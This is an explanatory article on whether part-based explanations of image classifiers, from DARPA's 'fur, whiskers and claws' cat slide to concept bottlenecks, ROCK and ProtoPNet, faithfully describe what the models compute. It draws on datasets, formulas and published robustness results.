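# Explaining image classifications by object parts: whether "it has fur, whiskers and claws" describes what the model computed

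## What a part explanation claims

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog", usually with a probability. A part explanation justifies the label by naming parts of the object, as in "this is a cat because it has whiskers and claws". Some systems find the parts first and compute the label from them. Others compute the label in some other way and generate the explanation afterwards. Both kinds can produce the same sentence, so a reader needs further evidence to tell them apart.

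The cat example comes from a slide by David Gunning, who managed the Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The slide, in the November 2017 programme update *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, contrasts two systems. Under "Today", a trained model outputs "This is a cat (p = .93)", and the user still has questions such as "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?". Under "Tomorrow", the output is "This is a cat", with the reasons "It has fur, whiskers, and claws" and "It has this feature", and a small image after the second. Gunning had shown prospective bidders an earlier version of the diagram, without the cat, on 11 August 2016, in slides with the same title. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reprinted the cat version as the concept behind the whole programme.

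DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes the intended user as somebody who depends on a system's output and has to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" it. One example is an intelligence analyst who receives a recommendation from a data-analysis algorithm and needs to know why the algorithm made it. DARPA left the method open. Bidders could redesign neural networks to make their internal features easier to explain, use other kinds of model with a more readable structure, or treat a finished model as a black box and fit a simpler model to its behaviour. They could also train a second network to write explanations, much as captioning networks write captions, "without explicitly identifying" the features of the first. DARPA also mentioned story generation as a way to "rationalize" plausible explanations.

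The slide does not show which of these is meant. It has boxes labelled "New Learning Process", "Explainable Model" and "Explanation Interface" between the training data and the cat sentence, but nothing about how a photograph leads to the word "whiskers". That is reasonable for a slide that states a goal, but its description would fit both a network that detects whiskers and a captioning model that has learnt what people usually write about cats.

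### Scores, parts and attributes

The last step of a typical classifier produces one number per class, the logit. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. When there are only two classes, the result depends on nothing but the difference between the two logits, the margin m:

p(cat) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = logit(cat) − logit(dog)

A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. If "dog" were the only alternative, the slide's 0.93 would correspond to a margin of about 2.6. In the most literal sense, explaining the classification means accounting for that margin. A part attribution does this by assigning each part a number for how much it contributed. The number only makes sense relative to an alternative, since what separates a cat from a dog may be useless for separating a cat from a lynx.

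Here, a part is a region of an object that people can name and point to, such as a paw or a beak. An attribute is a property of an object or of one of its parts, such as "furry" or "black bill". Both differ from the output of an object detector, a program that draws labeled boxes around the objects in a picture. A part detector does the same for one kind of part. A correct box around a cat's whiskers shows that software can find whiskers in that photograph, but not that a classifier used them.

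The slide's examples fit these terms rather badly. Fur is a covering with no location of its own, so an experimenter would have to hide most of the cat to hide its fur. "Furry" is better treated as an attribute. Dogs have fur too, which limits its value for telling cats from dogs.

Whiskers are very thin parts. Many classifiers first shrink the photograph, commonly to 224 pixels across. A whisker 3 pixels wide in a photograph 2,000 pixels across then becomes about a third of a pixel wide, a faint change in the colour of whatever lies behind it. A network may still detect that change. But the muzzle is much larger and always sits next to the whiskers, and training for the correct label alone does nothing to make the network represent the two separately.

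Claws are the hardest of the three parts to defend. A cat usually retracts its claws when it rests or walks, so many photographs of cats show none. In those cases, "it has claws" may be a general fact about cats that the picture doesn't support. Dogs cannot retract their claws this way, so visible claws would be, if anything, weak evidence for a dog. Even when a photograph does show a cat's claws, they may not have affected the margin.

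### A dataset with marked parts

To check claims about parts, researchers need images with the parts marked, which is why much of the work uses photographs of birds. The usual collection is CUB-200-2011, or CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It has 11,788 images of 200 species. For each image, five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, marked where 15 parts were and whether each was visible. The dataset uses the median of the five positions as the part's location. Workers also labelled each image with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. The attributes came from an online tool for identifying birds, and most describe the colour, pattern or shape of one part.

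Birds suit the purpose because the species share one set of parts and often differ only in details of them, and some sparrows look nearly alike even to experts. Part locations also helped the classifiers of the time. With parts marked by people, a simple classifier that Wah and colleagues trained named the right species for 17.3% of images, against 10.3% when software had to find the parts first. (Guessing would give 0.5%.)

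The visibility labels help with the problem with claws, because they let a researcher check whether a part named in an explanation was in view. However, CUB marks each part's location with a single point, not an outline, so it does not show where a wing ends and the back begins. Wah and colleagues also warn that part and attribute labels contain more error and more personal judgement than species names do. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some CUB images also appear in ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, so a network already trained on ImageNet may have been trained on some of the test pictures.

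### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation could name a part that is in view, and that the bird-watchers agree is the right one to name, and still misdescribe the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The paper is about models that process language, but the distinction applies directly to images. An explanation of an image classifier is faithful to the degree that it states what the computation depended on.

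An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and the reverse. If a classifier recognised cats mostly by the sofas they lie on, "because of the sofa" would be faithful but unconvincing, while "because of the whiskers" would convince nearly everyone and be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. They give the example of a judge who is shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons for it, and assumes those reasons describe how the model reached the prediction.

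Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. People can only report whether the explanation seems right. Labels that people supply cannot test faithfulness either, since they record what a model ought to have used. By this argument, a network whose attribute predictions match the CUB labels agrees with the annotators, but how it chooses a species remains unknown. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that when designers call a model interpretable by construction, that claim should be tested like any other.

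For DARPA's programme, Gunning and Aha wrote that researchers must assess explanations by how they help users, and listed the user's satisfaction, mental model, task performance and trust as measures. Some of these come close to measuring faithfulness, because a user who can predict what the system will do next has presumably learnt something true about it. Task performance is weaker evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlighted words had no bearing on the answers. Such explanations might help an analyst, but they wouldn't help somebody who wanted to know whether a classifier relies on whiskers.

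Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out, and a critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. One family of tests they describe, erasure, removes the portions of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes, or keeps only those portions and checks whether the output stays the same.

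### What a feature at the whiskers contains

Many part explanations are based on a map. For example, the system highlights the region around the whiskers to indicate that a feature there raised the score for "cat". A feature is a list of numbers that the network has computed for one position in the picture. The map shows that position but not which pixels determined the numbers. That depends on how the network is built.

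A convolutional network slides small windows of weights across the picture. If each window in the first layer covers 3 × 3 pixels, each number in that layer depends on 9 pixels. A second layer of 3 × 3 windows combines neighbouring results from the first, so each of its numbers depends on a square of 5 × 5 pixels. The region that can affect a feature is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width for a plain stack of layers:

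r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) × (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_(l−1))

Here k_l is the width of the window in layer l, and each s is the stride of an earlier layer, the number of positions its window moves at each step. If the first layer's window in the example moves two pixels at a time, the receptive field after two layers widens from 5 pixels to 7. It grows much wider over dozens of layers. Araujo and colleagues calculate a width of 195 pixels for AlexNet, an early deep network, and 483 for ResNet-50, a common later one. The second is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel picture. In the most recent networks they examined, the receptive field of each feature in the final layer usually covered the entire picture.

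The receptive field is an upper limit on which pixels could affect a feature. Pixels near its centre have more paths to the feature and so affect it more. A feature centred on the whiskers may well depend mostly on that area, though the ears can still contribute.

A vision transformer has no such gradual widening. It cuts the picture into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. The token for a patch containing a whisker therefore also represents some of the muzzle from the start. Each layer then updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, an operation called self-attention. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), the paper that introduced this design for image recognition, reports that some of the units that do this mixing draw on most of the picture even in the lowest layers, while others draw mainly on nearby patches.

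Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, tested how much information about the whole picture ends up in a single token of a transformer called ViT-B/16. The model's final classifying layer normally reads one extra token, which belongs to no patch and collects information for the label. They applied that layer, without retraining it, to the token of each image patch in turn. The layer classified 84.20% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly from the extra token and 75.75% on average from a single patch token, so a token from almost anywhere in the picture tends to be enough to name the object. They located this mixing of information across patches in the last layer. In earlier layers they found features that stayed local, such as one that responded to the gravel in a picture and not to the lizard on top of it.

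Later findings make that result about the earlier layers less reassuring. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes tokens in uninformative areas, such as plain background, that arise during the internal computation and hold information about the whole image. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured strong leakage between the parts of one object in modern pretrained transformers. Leakage means that the features credited to a part contain information from elsewhere in the picture. The way to rule it out is to isolate the part by encoding it from its own pixels only.

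### Three systems with the same explanation

In an invented example, three systems classify the same photograph as cat or dog. Each reports a margin of 2.0 in favour of cat, which is a probability of 0.88, and prints the same explanation: "cat, because of whiskers (1.2), claws (0.5) and fur (0.3)".

System A computes a score for each part from that part's own pixels and adds the scores up. When an experimenter covers the whiskers, the whisker score drops to zero and the margin falls to 0.8, a drop of 1.2, as the explanation predicted. The probability falls to 0.69. The label is still "cat", which is consistent with the explanation because it attributed only part of the margin to the whiskers. However, the region marked "whiskers" includes some muzzle, and the score may respond to that.

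System B also adds three scores, but it takes the whisker score from a feature located at the whiskers in a network that has already combined information from across the picture, so the score also depends on the rest of the face. When the experimenter covers the whiskers, the score falls only from 1.2 to 1.1, leaving a margin of 1.9 and a probability of 0.87. The printed sum was arithmetically correct, but it badly overstated the effect of the whiskers. It implied that hiding them would lower the margin by 1.2, and the margin fell by 0.1, a twelfth of that.

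The whiskers may still have mattered in system B. Perhaps whiskers and muzzle each suffice for most of the score, so that covering either one alone changes little. Even then, a separate credit of 1.2 for one of them would misdescribe the computation, because it treats their contributions as independent. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heat-map explanations rely on this assumption, which they do not endorse.

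System C has an ordinary classifier and a second component that receives only the word "cat". The second component looks up a stored explanation for that word, including the credit assigned to each part. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a less extreme version of this design, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote, and conclude that its explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. The classifier in system C may depend on whiskers, but then the stored explanation is right only by luck. Covering the whiskers would reveal that dependence, but the explanation would stay the same as long as the label did. If the experimenter crops out the paws and the label is still "cat", the explanation still gives the claws a credit of 0.5.

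## Training a network on named parts

The most direct way to build a classifier that can name whiskers is to label the whiskers in its training photographs. Part labels give the network a second task in addition to classification, such as deciding which pixels belong to the head. Training on this task may also change the network's class predictions, perhaps for the better. Whether the network uses the heads it finds to predict "cat" depends on its architecture, and two networks that are equally accurate at both tasks can differ in this.

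### Two early designs

Part models are older than deep networks. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2010) described a well-known one, the deformable part model, in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part-Based Models*. It slides a template for the whole object over the picture, along with several smaller templates for parts. Each template responds to a pattern of edges. Apart from a constant, the score for one placement of the templates is:

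score = match of the whole + Σ (match of part i − cost of displacing part i)

The penalty grows as a part moves away from its usual place, so a bent leg lowers the score without ruling the object out. Because the score is a sum, its terms directly give each part's contribution. But the parts have no names, because Felzenszwalb and colleagues trained the model with boxes around whole objects only, and the training procedure determined what each small template would cover. Any name, such as "wheel", comes from a person looking at the finished template.

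Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Part-based R-CNNs for Fine-grained Category Detection*, trained detectors for the whole bird and two named parts, the head and the body, on the CUB photographs. They picked boxes that scored well and lay in a plausible arrangement. A deep network computed features from each box, and a simple classifier predicted the species from all the features together. The head's features were computed from the head's box, which nearly isolates them from the rest of the bird. However, the classifier also received features of the whole bird, so it could in principle have recognised a species without using the head box.

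### A segmenter followed by a classifier

Later designs replace the boxes with a segmenter, a network that assigns every pixel to a part or to the background. Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, built a model of this kind in two stages. The segmenter receives the photograph and produces one map per part, in which a high number at some position means that the part is probably there. A tiny classifier receives the maps and nothing else:

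prediction = classifier(segmenter(image))

They tried several tiny classifiers. One shrinks each map to a 4 × 4 grid of averages before a small network reads it. Another reduces each map to five numbers: a confidence score, two coordinates for the part's centre, and its spread in height and width. Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

L = (1 − c) × L_class + c × L_parts

L_class is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. L_parts is the same measure for the part label of each pixel, averaged over all pixels. The weight c lies between 0 and 1, and at 0 the part labels have no influence. Training adjusts the segmenter to reduce both errors, so it learns to produce maps that help the classifier, which may not be the maps that show the parts most accurately.

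Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, removed that second influence. They trained the segmenter of their system, ROCK, on part labels alone and put fixed rules in place of the learnt classifier. For each class, ROCK marks where the parts of that class seem to be and keeps the largest connected patch for each part. It then checks whether the patches touch as they should. A bird's torso, for example, should touch its head. The score for a class is:

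S = Σ (N_r × P_r, for each rule r that holds) / Σ (N_r, for all rules of the class)

P_r is the segmenter's confidence summed over the two patches, and N_r is how often the rule held in the training photographs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that birds have two rules: head touching torso, which held 900 times in training, and torso touching wing, which held 300 times. If P_r is 60 for the first rule and 40 for the second in a new photograph, the score is (900 × 60 + 300 × 40) / 1,200 = 55. Hiding the wing reduces the second P_r to 0 and the score to 45. The difference of 10 correctly measures the wing rule's contribution as long as hiding the wing doesn't change the head and torso patches.

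### Attributes as the intermediate step

A concept bottleneck model puts attributes where these systems put maps. One network, g, predicts attributes such as wing colour from the image x, and a second, f, predicts the class from those predictions, so the output is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several ways to train the pair. For a training image with class y and annotated attributes c_j, joint training adjusts f and g together to minimise:

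L = L_class(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_j(g_j(x), c_j)

The number λ sets how much the attribute errors count. As it approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary classifier with attribute names attached to one of its layers. Sequential training has two steps:

1. Adjust g to minimise Σ_j L_j(g_j(x), c_j).
2. Keep g fixed and adjust f to minimise L_class(f(g(x)), y).

Here an error in predicting the class cannot change how g predicts attributes. Another variant, independent training, trains f on the annotators' attributes, and f receives g's predictions only when the finished model is used. Koh and colleagues found that all three kinds of model got the final answer wrong about as often as standard networks.

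None of these losses specifies where in the image an attribute appears. Because g predicts "black bill" from the whole photograph, it can lower its error by using anything that tends to accompany a black bill, including the rest of the bird. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) applied post-hoc explanation methods to trained bottlenecks and concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the input. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) examines a further problem, that the predicted values can carry information beyond the attributes they are named after.

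### Penalising pixels outside a marked region

It is also possible to leave the architecture alone and discourage the network from using the wrong pixels. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by penalising input gradients. The gradient at a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes very slightly. Apart from a routine penalty on large weights, the loss for one image is:

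L = −log p(correct class) + λ Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

Here x_d is the value of pixel d and p_k is the predicted probability of class k. An expert supplies the mask A, which is 1 at pixels the network should ignore and 0 elsewhere. If the expert marks everything except the cat, the network is penalised for any sensitivity to the sofa. Ross and colleagues report that models trained this way generalised much better when conditions differed between training and test, for example when an object no longer appears against the background it had in training.

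The penalty gives limited support for a part explanation, for two reasons. First, it concerns tiny changes, and a network whose output barely changes when the sofa is altered slightly may still give a different output when the sofa is removed. Second, it only discourages the use of pixels outside the region. If the region is drawn around the cat's head, a network could use the ears alone without being penalized for not using the whiskers.

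### Which parts a network can be taught

A network can learn to find a part from labels only if somebody has labelled that part. For *PartImageNet*, He, Yang and colleagues (2021) had annotators outline parts pixel by pixel in about 24,000 ImageNet photographs of 158 classes. They sorted the classes into 11 groups and gave each group its own list of parts, for a total of 40 labels. The list for quadrupeds, which include cats, is head, body, foot and tail. The head label includes horns because only some mammals have them.

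PASCAL-Part, an older dataset with 20 classes, is more detailed. Its label list, *pascal parts*, divides a cat into 17 parts: head, neck, torso, tail, nose, two eyes, two ears, four legs and four paws. Neither dataset has a label for a cat's whiskers, claws or fur. A network trained on PASCAL-Part could learn to mark a paw, but the claws would be an unlabeled part of the paw.

*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most extensive successor, which covers all 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet collection with 100 labelled photographs each. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on it. The lists of parts came from Wikidata or, where Wikidata had no clear answer, from volunteers who said which parts mattered to their own recognition of the object. For most quadrupeds the volunteers listed only head, body, foot and tail, though they added horns for a ram. When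 two parts overlapped heavily, the annotators usually marked only the larger one, so an acoustic guitar has a fingerboard but no strings. A rule like this tends to leave out whiskers, because they lie largely across the muzzle.

Even if somebody labelled whiskers, the usual pipeline might lose them. Li, Wang and colleagues shrank ROCK's part labels to a 28 × 28 grid, in which each cell covers 8 × 8 pixels of the picture. That grid is fine enough for a torso, but a whisker a third of a pixel wide would barely affect the label of its cell. So a network could not have learnt the fur, whiskers and claws in DARPA's cat sentence from the standard part labels, and a system that prints the sentence must have got those words from another source.

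### What part labels change

Most controlled comparisons of training with and without part labels test resistance to adversarial attacks. An attacker changes each pixel very slightly so that the classifier fails, while a person notices little or nothing. The attack's strength, ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel, measured in steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Researchers use parts because people recognise objects by their parts and are hard to fool this way, so a network trained to do the same might also be harder to fool.

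Sitawarin and colleagues tested their models on PartImageNet, using its 11 groups as the classes, so a cat and a dog both count as "quadruped". They trained the models on attacked pictures, a method called adversarial training, and measured accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at ε = 8. The baseline was an ordinary ResNet-50 of nearly the same size. For variants tested with several values of c, the table gives the one with the best accuracy on unaltered pictures.

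| Model | What its classifier receives | Outlines used in training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary features | None | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Two-stage | Maps | None | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Two-stage | Maps | Whole objects | 83.5% | 39.2% |
| Two-stage | Maps | Parts | 85.6% | 39.4% |
| Two-stage | Maps and the image | Parts | 82.6% | 38.7% |
| Two-headed | Features from before the maps | Parts | 86.1% | 38.9% |

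Part labels raised the two-stage model's accuracy on unaltered pictures by 8.7 points and left its accuracy under attack almost unchanged. The second result is partly by design, because Sitawarin and colleagues chose settings that matched the baseline's accuracy under attack and then looked for a gain on unaltered pictures. When they used a training method called TRADES and instead matched the models on unaltered pictures, at about 91%, the two-stage model scored 19.8% under attack and ResNet-50 scored 7.7%. On a five-class version of PASCAL-Part, where cat and dog are separate classes, the same comparison gave 29.9% and 12.6%.

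In the row for whole objects, outlines with no parts marked produced 6.6 of the 8.7 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the network where the object is and what shape it has. Dividing the object into parts seems to add only about 2 points.

The comparisons in ROCK allow a similar breakdown. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a series of models on ten PASCAL-Part classes without adversarial training, then attacked them at ε = 1. An ordinary classifier with the same underlying network scored 5.4%, a model that segmented whole objects 14.4%, one that segmented parts 19.4%, and the full system with its rules about touching parts 28.2%. On unaltered pictures, the ordinary classifier scored 80.0% and ROCK 80.7%. ROCK also relied less on texture than an ordinary ResNet-50. When the experimenters gave pictures of people the texture of a dog and allowed only the answers "person"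 and "dog", ROCK answered "person" for 45.9% of them and the ResNet-50 for 22.8%.

The increase from 19.4% to 28.2% is the least certain. The strongest attacks follow the gradient, and ROCK's rules are yes-or-no checks, which have no useful gradient. Li, Wang and colleagues wrote five attacks to get around this and also tried attacks that need only the model's outputs. ROCK still scored higher under all of them. But Li, Liu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on ROCK, later wrote that these non-differentiable checks may have led to an overestimate of ROCK's robustness.

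In another ROCK experiment, on 45 classes, Li, Wang and colleagues replaced the human part labels with regions found by an unsupervised program. These regions had no clear meaning such as "head" or "leg", and the rules about which regions touch came from counts in the training data. At ε = 0.5 this version scored 35.0%, against 37.6% with human labels and at most 30.0% for the ordinary classifiers, though it did worse than all of them on unaltered pictures. Most of the added robustness remained without anything a person would recognise as a named part, so robustness is poor evidence that a network uses the parts people have in mind.

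The gains shrink with more classes and more data. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the part-trained model of Li, Liu and colleagues scored 67.8% on unaltered pictures and 39.1% under attack at ε = 4. An identical network trained without part labels scored 67.1% and 38.1%. Part labels raised the average score over four kinds of attack from 19.3% to 20.8%. These gains required machine-made part labels for the rest of the training set, because training on the 100,000 hand-labelled photographs alone gave 65.5% on unaltered pictures and 33.0% under attack, worse than using no part labels. Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to those photographs.

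### Whether the decision runs through the parts

The two-headed model in the table has the same part labels as the two-stage model and also produces part maps, but its classifier branches off before the maps. It was as accurate as the two-stage model, both on unaltered pictures and under attack. If a user saw its answer next to an outline of head, body, foot and tail, the outline would look like the reason for the answer, even though the classifier had not used it.

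The 2026 model goes further, since Li, Liu and colleagues delete its part layers after training, leaving an ordinary ResNet-50 with better-trained features. They also built a two-stage version that still used the maps to classify images. It scored about the same, 67.3% and 38.7%, but had 60.9 million parameters instead of 25.6 million. Similarly, Koh and colleagues found that standard networks that predicted attributes as a side task made fewer errors in the final answer, but a user could no longer correct an attribute and see the answer change. If accuracy is the only goal, designers therefore have little reason to make the classification depend on named parts.

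The classifier in the two-stage model receives only the maps, so its decision must depend on them. Whether the decision depends on parts is less clear, because the labels already include the class. In this setup, PartImageNet has labels such as "quadruped head" and "bird head" but no general "head" label, and ROCK likewise gives every class its own separate set of parts. A segmenter that labels a region "bird head" has therefore already classified the animal as a bird, so citing the bird's head explains very little about why the model classified it that way.

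Two side experiments by Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that the maps work largely in this way. In the first, they removed the small network and added up the scores of all the parts belonging to each class, averaged over the picture. That model reached 84.5% accuracy on unaltered pictures, about one point below the best two-stage model with a 4 × 4 grid. They attribute the difference to the loss of the parts' positions. But in the second, they shrank each map to a single average, which also removes all positions, and accuracy was 83.9%, the same as with the 4 × 4 grid at the same settings. For these 11 classes, the classifier seems to need little more than the share of the picture that the segmenter assigned to each class's parts.

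Successful attacks left the outlines of the parts mostly correct but changed the class assigned to them. For example, a region could keep the shape of a quadruped's head but be labeled as the head of something else. The classes were therefore being distinguished inside the segmenter, a network built on ResNet-50, whose features can draw on the whole image. This is the same as system B from the earlier example, except that it uses maps instead of scores.

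There is still a good defence of training on human parts. Part explanations are usually criticised for repeating what people expect a cat to have, but here people build that expectation into the model on purpose. *Concept Bottleneck Models* includes the example of grading arthritis from an X-ray by way of findings such as bone spurs. A hospital may reasonably require the grade to depend only on those findings, even if an unrestricted network would have found other clues. If the architecture lets nothing else affect the grade, an explanation that lists the findings is accurate by design. The list might omit useful evidence, as Margeloiu points out, but that affects how well the model predicts, and in the comparisons above the loss of accuracy was small or absent.

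I think this defence succeeds when the architecture blocks the other routes from the image to the classification, and that giving the classifier only maps or attributes is not enough to block them.

The labels have to be shared between classes, so that "head" means the same thing for a cat and a dog. CUB's part labels are shared across bird species, as are those of PEEB, a bird classifier that matches parts to written descriptions. But a cat and a dog both have a head, a body, feet and a tail. With shared labels, finding these parts doesn't distinguish the two animals, so the classifier also needs attributes of the parts, such as the shape of the ears.

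The output passed from the part stage to the classifier must also have little room for information other than the parts. With PartImageNet's 40 labels, a 4 × 4 grid per part gives 640 numbers, each of which can take any value between 0 and 1. That leaves plenty of room for clues unrelated to parts, and joint training rewards the segmenter for encoding them. Concept bottlenecks have the same weakness, because they require each internal representation to predict its attribute but do not prevent it from encoding other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a stricter version in which the attribute must also predict the representation.

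Finally, the evidence for each part has to come from that part's own pixels. Sitawarin and colleagues tested their two-stage model, here without adversarial training, on objects pasted onto backgrounds from other classes. It classified 65.1% of these images correctly, compared with 58.6% for ResNet-50. Removing the background map from the classifier's input barely changed its accuracy (64.2%). The background may still cause some of the remaining errors by affecting the part maps themselves, which nothing in the design prevents.

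Parts are harder to detect in isolation from the rest of the object. In *Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari gave a part detector the class and appearance of the whole object as well as the appearance of the part. On PASCAL-Part, this raised mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, by 5 points over part appearance alone. A detector trained to find as many whiskers as possible will therefore tend to use evidence that the object is a cat. If a classifier then infers "cat" from the detected whiskers, its reasoning is partly circular.

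## Classifiers that find their own parts

PartImageNet and PASCAL-Part have no label for whiskers, but a classifier could still learn to use whiskers if they help separate cats from dogs. Some architectures are designed to show which parts a classifier has learned to use. They train only on pictures and class labels, and they split the score for each class among regions of the picture. Those regions often fall on something a person would call a head or a wing. But the training data doesn't identify any parts, so a name like "whiskers" comes from the person who reads the output, as with the deformable part model.

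### The forward pass of ProtoPNet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known design of this kind in *This Looks Like That*. Their model, ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network), justifies a bird's species with pairs of patches: this region of the new picture looks like that region of a training picture. Behind each pair is a prototype, a learned list of numbers as long as the feature at one position in the network. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of the 200 CUB species, or 2,000 in all. It classifies a picture as follows:

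1. A convolutional network turns the picture, 224 pixels square, into a 7 × 7 grid of features. Each feature is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. For each prototype, the model computes the squared distance d² to the feature at each of the 49 positions, by subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up.
3. It turns each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)). The tiny constant ε keeps the result finite when the distance is 0.
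4. It keeps the largest of the 49 similarities and discards the others.
5. For each class, it multiplies the 2,000 remaining similarities by that class's weights and adds them up. The sum is the logit.
6. The usual formula converts the logits into probabilities.

To show a user where a match occurred, the model enlarges the 7 × 7 map of similarities to the size of the picture and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of its values. The top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, which would fill a square 50 pixels wide if they all lay together. In a close-up of a cat's face, a square that size could contain some whiskers, part of the muzzle and an eye. The user sees the rectangle next to the prototype's training patch and the similarity. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the similarity is 6.499 for a box on a red-bellied woodpecker's head and 4.392 for a box on its wing.

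### A small numerical case

Suppose a cat-or-dog version has two prototypes per class, a 2 × 2 grid and features of only two numbers, with ε = 0.0001. All the values are invented. The first cat prototype is (0.9, 0.2), and the picture gives these features:

| Position | Feature | d² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Top right | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Bottom left | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.32 | 1.42 |
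| Bottom right | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.98 | 0.70 |

The model keeps 4.61 as the first cat prototype's similarity and draws its box in the top right. If the second cat prototype's smallest d² is 0.20, its similarity is 1.79. If the two dog prototypes' smallest d² values are 0.05 and 0.30, their similarities are 3.04 and 1.47. If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, the cat logit is 4.61 + 1.79 = 6.40 and the dog logit is 3.04 + 1.47 = 4.51. The margin is 1.89, which gives a probability of 0.87 for cat.

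The logarithm gives near-exact matches much higher similarity scores. If the top-right feature equalled the prototype exactly, its similarity would double to 9.21, although d² would fall by only 0.01. A drop in d² from 0.30 to 0.20 adds about a third of a point to the similarity.

The similarity is also never zero, because the numerator of the fraction is always larger than the denominator. Here the dog prototypes add 4.51 to the dog logit in a picture that may contain nothing dog-like. The user also gets a box for every prototype, because some position always has the largest similarity and some pixels are always in the top 5%. If a prototype usually matches paws and the picture shows no paws, the box falls somewhere else, and a low similarity is the only sign that the match is poor.

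### How training selects the prototypes

Chen and colleagues train the model in three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together, to minimise:

L = L_class + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep

L_class is the ordinary classification error. The cluster cost, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any feature of a training picture and any prototype of the correct class, averaged over all training pictures. Sep is minus the same average for prototypes of the wrong classes. Training therefore pulls features towards prototypes of their own class and pushes them away from the rest. During this stage, the weights stay fixed at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others.

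The second stage, projection, replaces every prototype with the nearest feature from a training photograph of its class. The prototype then equals the feature at one position in that photograph, which justifies illustrating it with a patch from there. Projection could change the model's answers, but Chen and colleagues prove that a correct answer stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly and the two highest logits are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, however, their formula requires a gap of almost 14, so the proof covers only very confident classifications.

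The third stage adjusts the weights, with a penalty that pushes each class's weights for other classes' prototypes towards 0. This reduces the number of explanations based on the absence of another species' features. On cropped photographs, the six finished models identified 76.1% to 80.2% of birds correctly, depending on the convolutional network. The largest drop in accuracy from the same network without prototypes was 3.5 points, and two of the models were more accurate with prototypes.

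No term in this procedure refers to parts. The cluster cost is low as soon as one of the ten prototypes lies near one feature of each picture, so the other nine need not match anything different. The separation cost also discourages prototypes for parts that classes share, so in a cat-or-dog model it would penalise a prototype that responded to fur in general. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) give an example from CUB in which a chipping sparrow prototype tends to match the wing but must not match the almost identical wing of a field sparrow. They also found that the third stage makes some of the weights between a class and its own prototypes negative, so a close match to a sparrow's prototype can lower the score for that sparrow.

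### Later changes to the prototypes

Several later models still match patches but change what a prototype is. *PIP-Net* (2023) shares prototypes between classes. Its first training stage uses no class labels and trains the network to assign the same prototypes to two altered copies of one picture. A classifier then adds up scores from a small selection of prototypes. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) write that this approach produces prototypes that correspond to consistent patches, but requires two training stages and two extra losses. *PIP-Net* still uses more than 500 prototypes, which could be too many for a user to interpret.

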